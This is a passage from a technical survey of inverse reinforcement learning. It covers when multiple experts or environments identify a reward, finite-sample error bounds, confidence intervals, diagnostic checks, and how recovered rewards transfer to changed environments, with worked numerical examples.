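For linear-quadratic problems, Cao and colleagues prove that two different discount factors always identify a quadratic reward up to a constant. The value function has only two unknown coefficients besides its constant. For each unknown, an expert's policy restricts the reward's coefficients to a line. The line's direction depends on the discount factor, so the two experts' lines can cross at only one point. The proof relies on an unstated assumption that the action shifts the average next state. If the action changed only the amount of noise, one pair of lines would stay parallel.

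In the earlier continuous example with gamma = 1/2, the rewards −(a + s/2)^2 and −(3/4) s^2 − (1/2) a^2 both explain the behavior of an agent that moves, on average, halfway back to zero. At gamma = 0.9, an agent with the first reward behaves as before. An agent with the second moves 66% of the way back on average, and the variance of its movements falls from 0.5 to 0.34, because the higher gamma gives more weight to the later penalties for a mistake.

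### How far apart the experts should be

As in the state-only case, passing the rank test does not guarantee a good estimate, and Cao and colleagues again recommend checking the singular values, here the ratio of the largest to the second smallest. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also warns against relying on the rank alone. It measures the difference between two environments by principal angles, which extend the angle between two planes to higher dimensions. The angles are taken between two sets, one for each expert, of the reward changes that the expert's behaviour cannot reveal. The first angle is always zero because both sets contain the constant changes, and the second is zero exactly when the sets also share a change that is not constant.

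The following table compares four possible partners for the original expert. The last column gives the error in u if the difference between the two experts' log odds is wrong by 0.01.

| Second expert | Second smallest singular value | Second principal angle | Error in u |
|---|---|---|---|
| gamma = 0.9 | 0.326 | 15.4° | 0.025 |
| gamma = 0.55 | 0.044 | 2.2° | 0.2 |
| gamma = 0.5, x leads to Y and y to X | 1 | 53.1° | 0.01 |
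| gamma = 0.625, actions fail one time in ten | 0 | 0° | No estimate |

The rank is especially untrustworthy when the observer has only estimated the transition laws, since almost any small error makes a deficient matrix look sound. Rolland and colleagues give a threshold for this case. If each estimated transition matrix is within epsilon of the true one in spectral norm, the true pair passes the test whenever the estimated matrix's second smallest singular value exceeds

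epsilon × sqrt(2k) × (the larger discount factor).

If the singular values in the table came from estimates, the pair with gamma = 0.9 would pass for any epsilon below 0.181, but the pair with gamma = 0.55 would pass only for epsilon below 0.040.

### Experiments with two or more experts

Cao and colleagues repeated their 10-state, 5-action experiment with a second policy. The first expert had gamma = 0.95, as before, and the second had gamma = 0.25 with the same reward and transition law. This gave the optimiser 100 equations for 70 unknowns, instead of 50 for 60. From the same starting points, it consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant. The remaining numerical errors were about ten times smaller than with one expert. Since the optimiser was given both policies exactly, the experiment confirms that the ambiguity disappears but does not test the method on sampled behaviour.

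Rolland and colleagues point out that this experiment did not check the value-distinguishing condition. They ran a version with 18 states, 5 actions and 100 random seeds, and found the required rank of 35 every time. Randomly drawn transition laws have no structure that would let a shared change to the reward go undetected, so this result is little evidence about problems that people design.

Their grid of 100 cells is a harder test. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and with probability alpha it lands in a random neighbouring cell instead of the intended one. The reward depends on the cell and is reduced by 30 for moving right, 20 for down, 10 for left and 0 for up, so no method that assumes a state-only reward could recover it. Two experts with gamma = 0.9 and alpha values of 0.2 and 0.4 were enough to identify the reward up to a constant, and so were two experts with the same alpha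 and different discount factors. Agents that walk into the edge stay put, so the checkerboard problem does not arise.

Adding an exogenous wind that pushes the agent one extra step gives the grid 400 states, one for each combination of cell and wind direction. Adding experts with different wind distributions narrowed the set of possible rewards until there were four experts. More experts did not narrow it further, and the reward was never fully identified. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number four reflects the number of wind directions.

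They also studied a standard model of a firm's investment, with 20 levels of capital, 20 levels of exogenous productivity and 20 investment rates. Two firms that differed only in how much their productivity fluctuates gave a matrix of rank 552, but identification requires rank 799. This leaves 248 free directions instead of one, far more than the 20 that the productivity levels alone explain.

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of three features (sales, capital after depreciation, and investment) brought the matrix to its full rank of 803, and the algorithm recovered the weights exactly. This success may be an effect of rounding capital to a grid of 20 levels. In the model's equations, next period's capital is the sum of the last two features, and current capital is the second feature divided by 1 minus the depreciation rate. Current capital minus gamma times next period's capital is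 therefore a weighted sum of the features. It is also a shaping term, so adding it to the reward would not change either firm's behaviour if both have the same discount factor. The full rank seems to come from the rounding, in which case the smallest singular value would be more informative than the rank.

### Letting the learner choose the environments

An experimenter who can change the environment does not have to find a suitable second expert. In the table above, exchanging the destinations of x and y works better than either change of discount factor, because it reverses the effect of u on the log odds without changing the effect of b.

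*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies a learner that chooses the environments in which it observes an expert, who maximizes reward without an entropy bonus. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh's method identifies a state-only reward up to a scale factor and a constant. Rolland and colleagues say it identifies the reward up to a constant only, but that would need a convention that fixes the scale, because without an entropy bonus, doubling every reward leaves the same policies optimal.

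A simple experiment shows how entropy changes what an expert's choices reveal. Suppose the reward in state Y lies between those in Z and X. The expert chooses once between staying in Y for ever and a lottery that sends it to X for ever with probability p and to Z for ever otherwise. Without an entropy bonus, the expert takes the lottery when p is above a threshold that gives the position of Y's reward between the other two. Each choice shows only whether p is above or below the threshold, but ten well-chosen values of p locate it to within 1/1,024. With an entropy bonus, how often the expert takes the lottery at a single p measures the difference in value between the lottery and staying in Y, in units of the temperature. A soft-optimal expert can therefore reveal the scale of the rewards as well, and two environments are typically enough.

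*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to choose environments for regularised experts. It builds on the principal-angle results, according to which environments identify the reward better when they differ widely, as measured by a large second principal angle. Its first experiment uses sets of environments constructed to have chosen angles, which are nearly equal for all pairs in some sets and deliberately uneven in others.

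### When the experts do not share a reward or a known discount

The main objection to combining experts is that real experts may not have the same reward, and that an observer seldom knows their discount factors. The residuals in step 4 reveal some violations of these assumptions, but not all. In the two-state example, suppose both experts care only about taking x, and the second values it 1.8 times as much as the first. They take x with probabilities 0.75 and 0.878, exactly as if both were rewarded for being in X. The same happens if their rewards are equal but the second expert's temperature is 5/9 instead of 1. In both cases the linear system has an exact but incorrect solution, so the residuals are zero and don't reveal the error.

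A wrong discount factor can be just as hard to notice. If the observer believes that the second expert has gamma = 0.7 instead of 0.9, the equations give 0.2u = 0.879. The inferred reward is 4.394 for being in X and −1.099 for taking x, which reproduces both policies perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) notes more generally that when discount factors are misspecified, the set of rewards that fit may exclude the true one even if the rank condition holds. It develops algorithms that estimate the shared reward and each expert's discount factor together. This cannot work in the two-state problem, where each new expert adds one equation for u and b but also one unknown discount factor, so adding experts never helps. Larger problems with more actions have many more consistency checks, which can help determine the discount factors.

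Inferring a separate reward for each expert avoids the assumption that they share one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* describes this approach as the default in earlier methods and criticises it as wasteful of data. The approach also leaves each expert's reward as ambiguous as if that expert were the only one observed. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing a single expert whose environment changes over time, as often happens in finance. It is more plausible that one investor keeps the same reward before and after a tax change than that two investors have the same reward. The observer must still assume that the investor has fully adapted to the change and that the change did not alter the reward.

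Rolland and colleagues also extend their result from entropy to any strongly convex, differentiable penalty on the policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this extension is too broad, because identification up to shaping can fail when the expert gives some action zero probability. For example, under the Tsallis bonus at temperature 1, both experts in the two-state problem always take x, whether the reward is 2 log 3 for being in X or log 3 for taking x. The matrix still has rank 3, but the second expert no longer distinguishes the two rewards.

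A binding limit on behaviour has a similar effect even with ordinary entropy. Suppose an expert at temperature 1 may take the better of two actions at most three-quarters of the time. It will take that action exactly three-quarters of the time whenever the reward gap is log 3 or more. A second expert under the same limit would add no information, whatever its discount factor.

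## Recovering a reward from finitely many demonstrations

The calculations so far took the expert's action probabilities as known. An observer with a finite record has to estimate them, so an inferred reward can now be wrong for two reasons. Call the reward that a method would return if it had the exact policy its *target*. Then

estimated reward − true reward = (estimated reward − target) + (target − true reward).

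The first difference is sampling error, which shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second comes from ambiguity, because the observer had to pick one of the compatible rewards and may have picked the wrong one. More data from the same expert do not change this second difference.

In the two-state example, suppose the observer sets the reward for y to zero. The target for taking x in Y is then log 3, or 1.099, but the reward that generated the behaviour is zero there. The estimate falls within about 0.13 of the target 95% of the time with a record of 10,000 steps, and within 0.013 with a million steps, so a longer record does not bring it closer to the true value of zero.

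### From action probabilities to rewards

Every compatible reward contains the term lambda log pi(a|s), so errors in the estimated probabilities affect the recovered reward through their logarithms. If the estimate of a probability p is off by a small amount e, its logarithm is off by about e/p. After n visits to a state, the standard error of the logarithm is therefore about sqrt((1 − p)/(n p)). For 100 visits, this is 0.1 when p is 1/2 and about 1 when p is 0.01.

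With p = 0.01 the count is so small that even this approximation fails. The true logarithm is −4.61, and these are the likeliest results of 100 visits:

| Times seen | Chance | Estimated probability | Logarithm | Logarithm after adding 1/2 to both counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 0 | minus infinity | −5.31 |
| 1 | 37.0% | 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.21 |
| 2 | 18.5% | 0.02 | −3.91 | −3.70 |

The last column assumes that the state has two actions. All three estimates are within 0.01 of the true probability, so each predicts the expert's behaviour well. But at temperature 1, seeing the action twice instead of once raises its inferred reward by 0.69, and if the action is never seen, its inferred reward is not finite.

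Adding half a count makes the reward finite, but its value then depends on the number added. For an action that never occurs in 100 visits to a state, adding 1 to both counts gives −4.62 and adding 0.01 gives −9.21. The data support only an upper limit. With 95% confidence, the action's probability is below about 0.03, so the logarithm of that probability is below about −3.5. If the expert never visits the state, the data don't provide an upper limit either.

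If v is fixed at zero, an error in one probability affects only the rewards in that state. But most restrictions make v depend on the estimated probabilities, so an error in one state also affects the rewards in others. Suppose the observer sets the reward for y to zero and estimates the probability of y in X as 0.20 instead of 0.25, with no error in Y. The inferred reward for x is then 1.27 in X and 0.99 in Y, instead of 1.10 in both.

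When the observer knows the transition law, the restrictions in the earlier sections give rewards that are linear in the log probabilities, apart from known terms. The observer can therefore calculate in advance how much a restriction will magnify errors. The state-only restriction magnified them by a factor of 20 when actions failed 45% of the time.

### Error bounds for the least-squares reward

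Belomestny and colleagues analyse a two-step estimate of their least-squares reward, the convention that picks the compatible reward with the smallest mean square. The first step fits a policy by penalised maximum likelihood, and the second applies the least-squares rule to its log probabilities. They assume that:

- the observer knows gamma and lambda;
- the record is one long run of N steps, whose dependence on its starting point fades geometrically, with mixing time tau;
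- every candidate policy gives each action a probability of at least alpha;
- the class of candidate policies has complexity D, which is roughly its number of free parameters.

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the relative entropy between the expert's policy and the fitted one, averaged over the expert's states, is then at most

(misfit of the best candidate policy) + D × tau/N

with high probability. The mean squared error of the reward has the same bound multiplied by lambda^2 and a factor that grows like log(1/alpha). If some candidate policy is exactly right, four times as much data halves the typical reward error. The least-squares rule adds no magnification of its own, because it is an orthogonal projection.

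The bound is consistent with the calculation for rare actions because its mean weights each state and action by how often the expert uses it. If the rare action appears twice in 100 visits, the relative entropy is only 0.003 and the weighted root-mean-square error of the logarithms is 0.07, although the rare action's own error is 0.69. An entry that accounts for a share w of the expert's steps can have an error up to 1/sqrt(w) times the overall root-mean-square error. For an action with probability 0.01 in a state that takes up a tenth of the steps, w is 0.001, so the error can be more than 30 times the overall one.

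Convergence is slower if the state consists of d continuous variables and the observer knows only that the soft action values are smooth. If these values have smoothness b (roughly, the number of derivatives they have), the squared error falls like N^(−2b/(2b + d)). For b = 2, halving the reward error takes 16 times as much data with four variables and 256 times as much with twelve. Belomestny and colleagues prove that no estimator can improve on this exponent when the shaping term is fixed and known. Their lower bound applies to a different reward from the least-squares reward, so it does not strictly rule out a faster estimate of the least-squares reward.

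The projection requires the transition law and the expert's long-run distribution over states. When the observer has neither, Belomestny and colleagues approximate the projection with a finite set of basis functions and a second, independent recording. The error bound for this version contains a factor of 1/(1 − gamma)^4, which is 160,000 at gamma = 0.95, and another factor that grows quickly if the basis functions are nearly redundant. These are worst-case factors, so the actual error may be much smaller, but they make the guarantee weak at realistic sample sizes.

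### What a fast rate means

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study reward weights fitted with the maximum-entropy dual, for a finite horizon and a known transition law. The excess loss is the amount by which the fitted weights' expected loss exceeds the lowest possible expected loss. Earlier analyses showed only that it falls like 1/sqrt(n) in the number of demonstrations n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate of 1/n, which statisticians call a fast rate. Reducing the bound by a factor of 100 takes 10,000 times as many demonstrations at the 1/sqrt(n) rate, but only 100 times as many at the 1/n rate.

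The error in the weights falls like 1/sqrt(n). Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of this error, so the excess loss falls faster, like 1/n.

One of the two quantities the theorem bounds is the relative entropy between the expert's and the fitted policy's distributions over whole demonstrations, minus the smallest value that the chosen features allow. If the features are inadequate, the fit still converges at the fast rate, but to the best approximation within those features.

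The other is the squared error of the weights, measured with the curvature matrix of the dual. Errors in combinations of weights that hardly affect behaviour add little to this measure, and errors along a flat direction add nothing. The theorem assumes there are no flat directions, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that when there are, it still applies to the combinations of weights that the behaviour determines.

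This measure can differ greatly from the ordinary error. Suppose an expert who starts in Y makes a single choice, without discounting, and receives theta for reaching X. With 10,000 demonstrations, the squared error times the curvature averages about 1/10,000 whatever theta is. At theta = 2 log 3, the expert takes x with probability 0.9, and the typical error in theta is 0.033. At theta = 6, the expert takes y about once in 400 choices, and the typical error is 0.20.

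For deterministic transitions and a correct model, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no estimator can beat this rate by more than a constant and logarithmic factors, even given a good initial guess of the weights. Behavioural cloning achieves the same rate with a suitable policy class. Inferring a reward therefore saves data only if the reward needs fewer parameters than the policy.

Random transitions make the dual less efficient. Suppose each action in the single-choice problem fails one time in ten, and theta is set so that the expert still takes x with probability 0.9. The dual then needs 2.56 times as many demonstrations as maximum likelihood for the same accuracy, because luck in the transitions affects its estimate of the reward. In larger problems the likelihood may not be concave, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method is both statistically optimal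 and computationally practical.

### Estimating a normalised reward by regression

These two analyses estimate a least-squares reward and a set of feature weights. Economists more often fix the reward of an anchor action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises this convention. The observer chooses a reference policy nu(a|s) and sets the average reward under it to a known number g(s) in each state. An anchor is the special case in which nu always takes the same action. For every choice of nu and g, exactly one compatible reward meets this condition.

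The method, called GenPQR, works at temperature 1 in three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
2. Subtract g(s), treat the result as a reward, and estimate the action values Q(s, a) of an agent that follows nu. Repeated regression can do this without a model of the transitions.
3. Return Q(s, a) − (average of Q(s, ·) under nu) + g(s).

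The reward in step 3 has the required average, and it differs from the log-probability reward only by shaping. In the two-state example, weighting x and y equally and setting g to zero gives 0.549 for x and −0.549 for y. To change the normalisation, the observer repeats steps 2 and 3 with the same classifier.

The error bound multiplies the errors of both stages by the square root of the largest ratio nu(a|s)/pi(a|s). An anchor that the expert takes 1% of the time contributes a factor of 10, so the reference policy should favour actions that the expert takes often. The bound multiplies the classifier's error by a further factor of order 1/(1 − gamma).

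The bound probably overstates the effect of rare actions. The proof uses a factor of 2/p to get from relative entropy to the squared error of the logarithms, where p is the smallest action probability. The corresponding factor in Belomestny and colleagues' proof is log(1/p) + 2, apart from a constant. At p = 0.001, the first factor is 2,000 and the second is about 9.

In simulations with 2,500 demonstrations, increasing the number of actions from 5 to 40 reduced the number of times the expert took the anchor action from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR, an earlier method, learns its values only from those steps, and its mean squared reward error rose above 4. GenPQR uses all the steps, and its error stayed below 0.5. Both methods correctly assumed that the anchor's reward was zero, so the experiment measures estimation error, not ambiguity in the reward.

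Another experiment replaced the assumed anchor with a second data set, which recorded states and outcomes but not actions. The expected outcome was the reward, so the average outcome in each state supplied g, with the expert's own policy as nu. With 5,000 such records, the error was 0.210, compared with 0.443 for GenPQR with the anchor. The second data set removes ambiguity by adding information that behaviour alone lacks, but only if the observer knows the temperature in the outcome's units.

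Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues (2025) present a related estimator that trains the action values jointly on the negative log-likelihood of the choices and the error in the Bellman equation. The Bellman equation constrains the values only for the anchor action, whose reward is known, while for any other action it defines the reward.

When transitions are random, the squared error on single recorded steps is too large by gamma^2 times the variance of the next state's value. If actions in the two-state example fail one time in ten, the excess is 0.109 even for the true values. Minimising the uncorrected loss therefore favours values that vary too little between possible next states, so the method corrects for this bias.

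### Confidence intervals and what they cover

Many applications need only one number, such as how much one policy gains over another. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) shows how to obtain a confidence interval for such a number from flexible machine-learning estimates. The method is semiparametric, which here means it assumes the softmax model of choice but no particular formula for the reward or the transition law.

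Flexible methods smooth the data, which can introduce a bias that is large compared with the random error. This bias can be estimated and reduced by adding a correction. Suppose we want to estimate the log probability of an action that the expert takes a quarter of the time, which is −1.386. A classifier that smooths too much gives a probability of 0.20, whose logarithm is −1.609. If the action makes up a quarter of a separate sample, the correction adds 0.25/0.20 − 1 = 0.25, which gives −1.359 and reduces the error from 0.223 to 0.027. With many steps, a further term corrects for errors in the estimated action values.

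The usual 95% interval is valid in large samples only if every action has a probability above some positive floor and the errors of the first-stage estimates shrink fast enough, typically faster than n^(−1/4). In simulations without the correction, the bias in a fixed policy's value grew from 0.046 with 2,500 demonstrations to 0.082 with 10,000. The correction reduced the bias at 10,000 demonstrations to 0.014. Across two target quantities and three sample sizes, the intervals contained the true value 90% to 97% of the time.

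Whether a confidence interval is valid depends on the quantity it is meant to estimate. In the two-state example with the reward for y set to zero, 10,000 steps give an interval of about 0.97 to 1.22 for the reward of x in Y. Such an interval is valid for the normalised reward but almost never contains the true reward, which is zero. The difference in return between "always x" and "always y" is 2.197 under every compatible reward, so an interval for it covers the true difference at the stated rate, provided the behavioural model and discount factor are right.

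Van der Laan and colleagues also analyse 731 episodes of illness among employed people, who chose each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. They estimate the effect of ruling out doctor's visits for the first three days. The estimated change in return is 0.383 (0.310 to 0.455) at a discount factor of 0.90 and 0.409 at 0.99. The normalised reward for staying at home on the first day without seeing a doctor changes much more, from 0.176 (−0.077 to 0.429) to 0.859 (0.347 to 1.370). The intervals are calculated with the discount factor treated as known, so they don't include uncertainty about it.

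Removing an option can never help a soft-optimal agent once the entropy bonus, or the hidden shocks in the economists' version, is included. The return leaves this term out, so the positive change in return does not mean that people benefit from losing an option.

### A routine for finding the cause

To find out why an inferred reward is unreliable, an observer can run these checks:

1. Fit the same data from several starting points.
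2. Compare the fitted policies, both as probabilities and as log probabilities.
3. Compare the fitted rewards, before and after removing shaping.
4. Fit again on resampled data, drawing whole demonstrations because steps within one are not independent.
5. Compute the condition number of the system that selects the reward, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, leaving out the zero that corresponds to an additive constant.

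For step 3, the projection that Belomestny and colleagues use can be applied to the difference between two rewards, r1 and r2. The distance between them is the smallest root-mean-square value, over the expert's steps, of

r1(s, a) − r2(s, a) − w(s) + gamma × (sum over s' of P(s'|s, a) w(s'))

for any function w. In the two-state example, the state reward and the action reward differ by 1.06 after subtracting the best constant, but the distance between them is zero.

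Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance in 2021 that is also unaffected by shaping and doesn't require the transition law, but it is unaffected by positive rescaling too. It is therefore zero between a reward and its double, although at a fixed temperature their policies take x with probabilities 3/4 and 9/10. The projection gives 0.43 for the same two rewards.

Two rewards that differ only by shaping give the same policy in the demonstrators' environment, so steps 2 and 3 test the same thing with different weights. Both steps use averages, which hide rare actions, so it helps to list the individual log probabilities that differ most.

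| Result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Policies differ between starting points | The optimiser has not converged, or has found a local minimum | More iterations or a convex formulation |
| Policies agree, and rewards agree only after removing shaping | Ambiguity | A justified restriction, or a second expert or environment |
| Policies agree on common actions but not on the log probabilities of rare ones | Too few sightings | More visits to those states, or upper limits instead of estimates |
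| Starting points agree, but resampled data give different rewards | Sampling error, magnified if the condition number is large | More data or a better-conditioned restriction |
| All fits agree | A precisely estimated target | Outside evidence that the target is the true reward |

Cao and colleagues' experiment with a single expert is an example of ambiguity.

The Bellman error can be small even when the optimiser has not converged. Rawat and Rust point out that adding a constant C to every value changes the error by only (1 − gamma) × C. At gamma = 0.99, values that are all 100 too high have an error of 1. Such a shift doesn't affect the policy, so it is better to compare values after subtracting the value of a reference state.

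A penalty on the weights can also make all the fits agree, as it did with the features "in X" and "in Y". The observer should therefore repeat the first three steps without the penalty before concluding that the data determine the reward.

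## Using the recovered reward when the environment or the expert model changes

A reward can pass all of these checks and still differ from the expert's. This does not matter if the observer only wants to imitate the expert in the same environment, because all compatible rewards have the same soft-optimal policy there.

In their 2023 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a bound for such imitation that needs no condition on identifiability. The observer averages the features over N demonstrations of T steps and fits a linear reward whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most 1. Suppose the expert's reward has this form, with d features, none larger than R in size. With

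N = (32 R^2/epsilon^2) × log(2d/delta)

T = log(epsilon/(8R))/log(gamma),

both rounded up, the fitted policy scores within epsilon of the expert under the expert's true reward, with probability at least 1 − delta. Scores here are averages per step, meaning discounted totals times 1 − gamma. For 36 features of size at most 1, gamma = 0.9, epsilon = 0.1 and delta = 0.05, this requires 23,272 demonstrations of 42 steps.

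In a different environment, the compatible rewards can lead to different policies. When x and y swap destinations in the two-state example, the agent goes to X on 3/4 of its moves under the state reward and on 1/4 under the action reward.

The gap identity gives the loss from planning with the wrong reward. If the state reward is true and the planner uses the action reward, the loss is 0.549 in each state, or 1.099 over two discounted visits. The resulting policy scores 1.674, so the planner would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and choose each action with equal probability, which scores 2.485.

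Copying the expert's policy has the same problem, because it amounts to planning with the log-probability reward, whose soft-optimal policy is the same in every environment.

The web-clicking experiment of Mu and colleagues shows that copying behavior can lower the return when the environment changes, even if the reward is known. A new interface let the model make two clicks in one decision. The best attainable return rose slightly, but the gap between it and the trained model's return grew about ten times as much, so the model's return fell. After further training under the new interface, the model succeeded more often than both the original model and a model given equal further training under the old interface.

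The loss from a wrong reward grows with the size of the change. The table supposes that each action leads to the other state with some probability of failure, and that the state reward is true:

| Probability of failure | Best probability of x | Probability of x under the action reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.746 | 0.750 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.707 | 0.750 | 0.009 |
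| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.262 |
| 1 (swapped) | 0.250 | 0.750 | 1.099 |

### When a partly identified reward transfers

A reward does not have to be unique to be useful in a new environment. What matters is whether the part that the experts left undetermined affects behaviour there. Rolland and colleagues turn this into a test for two observed experts and a third environment. Let M_12 be the matrix from their rank test for the two experts, and M_123 the larger matrix that also includes the third environment. With n states, every reward compatible with both experts gives an optimal policy in the third environment if and only if

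rank(M_123) = rank(M_12) + n.

Adding the third environment must leave the number of free directions unchanged. If the number falls, an expert in the third environment would provide new information about the reward, so some reward that fits the first two experts gives a suboptimal policy there.

For a single expert, the same reasoning requires the matrix for the old and new environments to have rank n. In the two-state example, this matrix has rank 2 when the new environment has gamma = 0.625 and actions that fail one time in ten, so any compatible reward learned from the original expert works there. The matrix for the swapped environment has rank 3, which does not meet the condition.

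On the checkerboard grid, the recovered reward can transfer to a new environment even though it is not uniquely identified. The undetermined offset between white and black cells has no effect in any environment where the agent still alternates between colours. It matters once the agent can stand still, because a planner with the wrong offset might then stay on a white cell for ever. Similarly, an undetermined bonus for rainy days is harmless until the agent can influence whether it gets rained on.

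Rolland and colleagues tested this on their windy grid. The reward was not identifiable from four experts, but any reward compatible with them was good enough for a new wind distribution. The recovered reward was visibly different from the true one, yet the policy trained on it under the new wind matched the optimal policy.

Their investment model also passed the test, despite its 248 free directions. The behaviour of the two observed firms, which had productivity shocks of sizes 0.02 and 0.04, was enough to predict the behaviour of a third firm with shocks of size 0.6.

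They also ask when two experts who differ only in discount factor are enough to predict behaviour at any third discount factor. A sufficient condition is that some action commutes with every other, meaning that the order of the two actions doesn't change where the agent is likely to end up. On an endless grid, going left and then up leads to the same cell as going up and then left. Walls can break this condition, because an agent at the left edge that goes left and then right ends up one cell further right than if it reverses the order. Prediction still worked in their walled grid, so the condition is not necessary. Without it, though, prediction can fail, as it does in their example with two non-commuting actions.

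### Transfer to many environments at once

Rolland and colleagues' test applies to one specified environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour want a reward that works under every transition law close to the original and under any limits on the agent's expected costs, which requires a much stricter condition. With an entropy bonus, recovering such a reward is possible if and only if all the compatible rewards in the chosen class differ from the true one by a constant. They prove this using two transition laws, arbitrarily close to the original, such that only a constant change to the reward is harmless under both. In the weather example, some nearby laws let an action slightly change the chance of rain.

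The theorem requires the new policy to be exactly right. A user may not need this, since in the table of failure rates the wrong reward led to a loss of only 0.0001 at a 1% failure rate. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by the same authors, therefore uses principal angles to give sufficient conditions for approximate transfer. These cover transfer from one expert to nearby transition laws, and from two sufficiently different experts to any transition law.

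The underlying geometry is simple. For one expert, take a reward change of size c that the expert's behaviour cannot reveal. In a new environment, its distance from the nearest harmless change is at most

c × sin(largest principal angle between the two environments).

For two experts, suppose a reward error is within distance d of the changes that each expert's behaviour cannot reveal. Its distance from a constant is then at most

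d/sin(half the second principal angle).

For the original expert in the two-state example, this multiplies errors by up to 2.2 if the partner acts in the swapped environment, 7.5 if the partner has gamma = 0.9, and 51 if the partner has gamma = 0.55.

Transfer can also fail when the expert was under a limit that no longer applies. Suppose one of two actions has a reward 2 higher than the other, and an expert at temperature 1 may choose it with probability at most 0.75. An observer who ignores the limit infers a reward difference of log 3 instead of 2. The observer therefore predicts that the expert will still choose the better action with probability 0.75 after the limit is lifted, but the true probability is 0.88.

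An observer who knows the limits can include them. For a reward that is linear in features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a sufficient condition for exact recovery,

rank[Phi, Xi] = rank(Phi) + rank(Xi),

where the columns of Phi are the features and those of Xi are the shaping directions and the limited costs. In words, no reward in the class may look like a combination of shaping and penalties for the limited costs.

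They tested this on a grid of 36 cells where the expert could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two regions. They fitted rewards to the expert's exact occupancy measure and then removed the limits. They used two reward classes, one with a feature for each of the 20 boundary cells, which satisfied the rank condition, and one with a feature for every cell, which did not.

| Method and features | Occupancy error with limits | Occupancy error without limits | Score lost without limits |
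|---|---|---|---|
| Limits included, 20 features | 0.00000001 | 0.0000001 | Practically 0 |
| Limits included, 36 features | 0.000002 | 0.021 | 0.0017 |
| Limits ignored, 20 features | 0.095 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Limits ignored, 36 features | 0.009 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

The last row shows the practical risk of fitting a reward without the limits. With 36 features, such a reward reproduced the expert's behaviour fairly well, because it could penalise the restricted cells instead, but it gave the worst result of all once the limits were removed.

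### Estimating a policy for the new environment

With finite data, the planner has to estimate both the expert's reward and the new environment. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using two data sets. The source data record an expert's moves in the old environment, and the target data record moves in the new one under any policy. Neither data set contains rewards. Hao and colleagues select one reward by normalisation, as in the previous section, so their results concern estimation error rather than ambiguity in the reward.

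The obvious method is modular. It estimates the normalised reward first and then solves the soft Bellman equation of the new environment as if that reward were exact. Any error left in the source equation passes straight into the new reward. Their coupled method solves both equations together, which has the same effect, to first order, as replacing the error b_2 in the target equation by

b_2 + (I − Pi)(I − gamma_1 × P_1)^(−1) b_1.

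Here b_1 is the error in the source equation, P_1 describes the old environment when the agent follows the anchor policy, and Pi averages over actions under that policy. The added term cancels the shift in the reward caused by the source error.

In the two-state example, let y be the anchor, with reward zero. If the optimiser stops when its source value for x is 0.2 too low, the modular method gives x a reward of 0.899 instead of 1.099, and the correction adds the missing 0.2. The correction relies on the estimated transition law, so it cannot fix errors in that estimate. It changes nothing when the source equation is already solved exactly.

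With probability at least 1 − delta, the mean squared error of the coupled method's target action values is at most

4 M_1 × sqrt(2 log(2 N_1/delta)/n_1) + 4 M_2 × sqrt(2 log(2 N_2/delta)/n_2),

where n_1 and n_2 are the numbers of recorded moves, and N_1 and N_2 count the combinations of candidate functions. M_1 and M_2 grow when the values are large or the data seldom cover the situations that the new policy will meet. The modular bound has the same form with larger numerical factors and a different M_1. The loss from using the estimated policy is at most the square root of this error times

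B × sqrt(k × kappa)/((1 − gamma_2) × lambda_2 × sqrt(p)),

where B bounds the action values, k is the number of actions, kappa measures coverage, lambda_2 is the new temperature and p is the smallest action probability of the optimal policy. Because of the two square roots, halving the guaranteed loss takes 16 times as much data from both environments.

Hao and colleagues compared the methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, using 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. At the lowest temperature, the coupled method reduced the squared error of the state values from 83.38 to 6.74, but the policy's loss fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. Much more accurate values don't necessarily change many decisions, so someone who only needs a policy gains little here.

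Another variant, which corrects the modular solution, had a squared reward error of 18.62, compared with 5.63 for the modular method. But its state values were far better, with an error of 6.42. So the size of a reward error is a poor guide to how well the reward will transfer.

### Predictions that survive a normalisation

Economists often estimate rewards to predict the effect of an untried policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Danish car taxes, which had been high for so long that past data gave little evidence of what a cut would do. Economists usually assume that the reward for one action in each state is known. Rawat and Rust call this assumption far from innocuous, because rewards that fit the data equally well can predict different behaviour under new transition probabilities.

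Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that some predictions are nevertheless identified when the reward is not. The formula for compatible rewards explains which ones. Two such rewards differ by a shaping term, so they make the same prediction if the term is still only shaping after the change. The two-state example gives these probabilities of taking x:

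| Change | State reward | Action reward |
|---|---|---|
| A fee of 0.5 for each use of x | 0.645 | 0.645 |
| All rewards doubled | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Rewards in X halved | 0.634 | 0.591 in X, 0.715 in Y |
| Effects of x and y swapped | 0.250 | 0.750 |

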